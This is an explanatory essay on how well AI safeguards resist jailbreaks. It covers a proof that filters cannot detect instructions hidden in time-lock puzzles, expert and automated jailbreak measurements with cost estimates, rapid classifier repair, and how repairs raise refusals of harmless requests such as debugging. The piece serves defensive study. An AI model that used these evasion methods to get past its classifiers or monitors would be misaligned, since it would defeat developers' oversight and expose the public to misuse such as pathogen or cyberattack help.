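The researchers tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words to a message or replace up to 20 with synonyms. They then built a filter that calculated which changes the spammer would gain from making and adjusted for them. The table shows the results when blocking a legitimate message counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

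| Filter and spammer | Spam missed | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, no disguise | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguises, added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Filter that expects disguises, synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The ordinary filter missed every message with added words. The other filter did as well as if the spammer had never adapted, and it blocked no legitimate messages. But the researchers gave this filter a great advantage by assuming that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer did not expect the filter to change.

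Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spam filter and spammers that kept adapting to each other. Words that spammers added to make their messages look innocent became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The filter then stopped treating those words as suspicious, and spammers started using them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels for as long as the simulation ran.

The game doesn't fully describe chat models, because it allowed only the spammer to change a message. Honest users of a chat model also reword their requests after a block. Attackers' potential gains also vary much more than spammers' do. The same classifier could deter someone who wants a small advantage but not a ransomware gang that expects to make a million dollars.

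A jailbreak also becomes more useful to attackers as models improve. In tests that OpenAI reports, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-5.6 Sol attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Sol completed the attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. If a jailbreak takes as much effort to find as it did a year ago but gives access to a much more capable model, attackers have gained.

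### What a proof about filters rules out

A more pessimistic result comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to write but take a fixed amount of computing time to solve, however many processors work on them. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in one of these puzzles and puts it inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The chat model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

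The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings when it checks a prompt, and that the model unlocks hidden instructions and follows them.

The assumption about speed is realistic, since Anthropic's classifiers cost far less to run than the models they guard. A developer could use a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then need a way to make the filter itself trustworthy.

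The last assumption is much less realistic. The researchers built their model specially for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be "contrived", but they reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network by using a kind of flaw that people had regarded as theoretical. That precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the proof, but it does not establish that Claude or ChatGPT has the weakness, and neither does the proof.

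The proof also applies only to filters that read prompts. If the model answers a hidden request in plain language, a classifier that reads the answer may still catch it. The researchers have a separate proof about outputs, which applies even to filters with more computing power than the model. It concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that saves money by subtly excluding certain customers. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is easy when harm is easy to recognise. Harm is easier to recognise in a complete recipe for a nerve agent than in a program that could either test a patch or attack a computer.

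The proof doesn't cover probes, because they read the model's internal activity, which includes the results of computation that a separate filter doesn't have the computing power to do. The researchers conclude that filters without access to that activity cannot make a model safe. Anthropic and OpenAI already use probes, though nobody has proved that a probe would catch every hidden instruction.

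### Time to a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose from ten minutes on an earlier model to more than seven hours on a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase. The experts used a publicly known technique on the earlier model but had to invent their own for the later one. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an improvement "between model generations", but the comparison covers only two systems, both tested on biology.

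Progress has been much slower elsewhere. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. On the same subject, the latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours.

The UK AI Security Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to break, and in a public contest capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The institute adds that subjects with fewer honest uses may be easier to defend. Harmful and harmless requests on such subjects are easier to tell apart, so a developer can block more of the harmful ones before it affects many honest users.

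Cybersecurity has many honest uses, and the 2026 figures for OpenAI's models show no clear improvement there.

| Model | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–25 | Biology | 10 minutes |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biology | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 10 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
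| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round of testing |

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cybersecurity request the institute tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Claude Fable 5 held up better, because the institute could not reliably get it to complete a long malicious task in the time available.

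Safeguards may have improved even if the hours needed to break them stayed flat, because attackers improve too. Davies said his team had responded to every advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks, and that developers were "a long way from cracking it". If his team was better in July than in February, a model that took the same time to break in July was better defended. But real attackers can improve as well, so the time needed to break a model is a more useful measure of who is gaining than the strength of the safeguards alone.

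The biology safeguards on some models also remain weak. New York Times reporters watched the institute's staff get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot after a program had sent it thousands of prompts (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot.

### The price of a jailbreak

The testing organisation FAR.AI measures cost instead of time. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four models in July. The testers split known jailbreaks into components, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find one.

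| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58, or $24 for cybersecurity alone |

FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute measured different things, which explains why their results for GPT-5.6 Sol seem inconsistent. FAR.AI simulated an attacker with little skill who combines public techniques, and it calls its ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The institute's specialists invent new techniques and had unusual access to Sol's monitor. Together, the tests suggest that the strongest safeguards have made copying public techniques much less useful but have done less to stop experts.

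The costs also do not reflect how many harmless requests each model blocks. When FAR.AI published the costs, Fable 5 was still blocking almost all biology requests, which makes a universal biology jailbreak harder to find.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends on the weakest advanced model, because an attacker can try another model when one refuses. As with open-weight models, this applies only to tasks the weaker model can do.

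### Watching many requests

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated attack that defeated two leading classifiers, though preparing it raised many flags. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that developers should check single exchanges and also look for patterns across many requests.

How much a developer can learn from a series of flags depends on the classifier's false-positive rate. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges at random, an honest user can expect about half a flag in 1,000 exchanges, so ten flags would be overwhelming evidence of something unusual. But under Fable 5's launch rules, a virologist might have collected hundreds of flags in 1,000 exchanges, and an attacker could have gone unnoticed among such users. Narrowing a classifier therefore makes its flags more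 informative, as well as reducing complaints.

### How quickly can developers repair a classifier?

If developers cannot prevent every jailbreak, they can try to make each one useless soon after somebody finds it. Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed this in *Rapid Response* (2024) because attackers had often broken new defences within hours of release.

The researchers tested six known kinds of jailbreak on three language models guarded by Llama Guard 2. They gave the defenders one successful example of each kind. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per kind, and the researchers retrained the classifier on these and harmless requests. Attacks of the same kinds became more than 240 times less likely to succeed, and altered versions, which the classifier had not seen, became more than 15 times less likely.

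The generated examples accounted for most of the classifier's improvement. When the researchers retrained it on only the original examples, about 12 percent of all attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3 percent when they used the full set. They also tried blocking fixed patterns of text, which worked well on the attacks it was designed for but much less well on altered ones.

Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks in advance, but real attackers can study a repair and respond to it. Their method also works only if the developer notices the jailbreak quickly and each failure does little damage before the repair.

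Anthropic adopted much the same plan in May 2025. It said it would make jailbreaks harder to find, detect those that people still found, and retrain its classifiers on synthetic versions of them. OpenAI now also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses have not returned.

How often attackers have a working jailbreak depends on how fast they find one and how fast the developer repairs the classifier. Suppose a group of attackers works around the clock, takes T hours to find each jailbreak and can use it for R hours before the developer repairs the classifier. If the group starts looking for another only after the repair, it has a working jailbreak for R / (R + T) of the time.

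| Time to find a jailbreak | Repair after two weeks | Repair after one day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 98% | 77% |
| 70 hours | 83% | 26% |

Developers have to make jailbreaks harder to find and also fix them quickly. Making them ten times as hard to find achieves little if each one works for two weeks, and fixing them within a day doesn't help much if attackers need only seven hours to find the next.

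R includes the time before the developer learns of the jailbreak, which may make up most of R. Bounties can shorten this time if honest researchers look for the same weaknesses as criminals and find them first. If 95 of every 100 equally skilled searchers would report what they found, one of those 95 will be first 95 percent of the time. In the other 5 percent of cases, the developer has to discover the jailbreak through its own monitoring. Researchers also need a way to report what they find, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers' reporting channels are inadequate.

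### Why repairs overreach

When a new jailbreak appears, a developer usually has only a few examples and has to guess which of their features matter. If the variations generated from them are too broad, they will include text that honest people write. In Peng and colleagues' tests, all five repair methods raised the refusal rate on harmless conversations. Retraining the classifier raised it least, perhaps partly because the training data included conversations from the same collection as the test conversations.

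An average over ordinary conversations can also hide an increase in refusals of one kind of request. If debugging requests make up 2 percent of a test set and a repair blocks an additional 5 percent of them, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic expected its June 2026 repair to affect programmers this way and released it anyway.

A developer under pressure has reason to accept such a result. If the repaired classifier misses a variation of a jailbreak that has been in the news, many people will hear about it, but extra false positives are spread among thousands of people, most of whom will just use another model. The developer can reduce the false positives later with more harmless examples, but until then those from several hurried repairs can add up.

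### Is slow, costly and visible enough?

Developers aim to make evasion slow, costly and easy to detect, but some critics want safeguards that reliably work. In June 2026, American officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer has achieved for a system open to the public. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is more reasonable. It requires models to withstand known kinds of attack that other developers already defend against, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come close to meeting it.

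Slowing attackers down is most useful when they need a model's help for a long time. An extortion campaign against many companies takes many steps, and each gives the developer another chance to notice and close the account. Delay helps much less when one answer is enough to cause serious harm, because any repair comes too late. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that rapid repair may not be enough in such cases.

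Even a good safeguard on one company's model only delays misuse, because other developers eventually build models with the same abilities and weaker protection. The UK AI Security Institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. It estimated that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by four to eight months. That is enough time to find and patch many software flaws, but probably not to develop and distribute a vaccine against a new pathogen. The critics therefore have a much stronger case for demanding reliability in biology than in cybersecurity.
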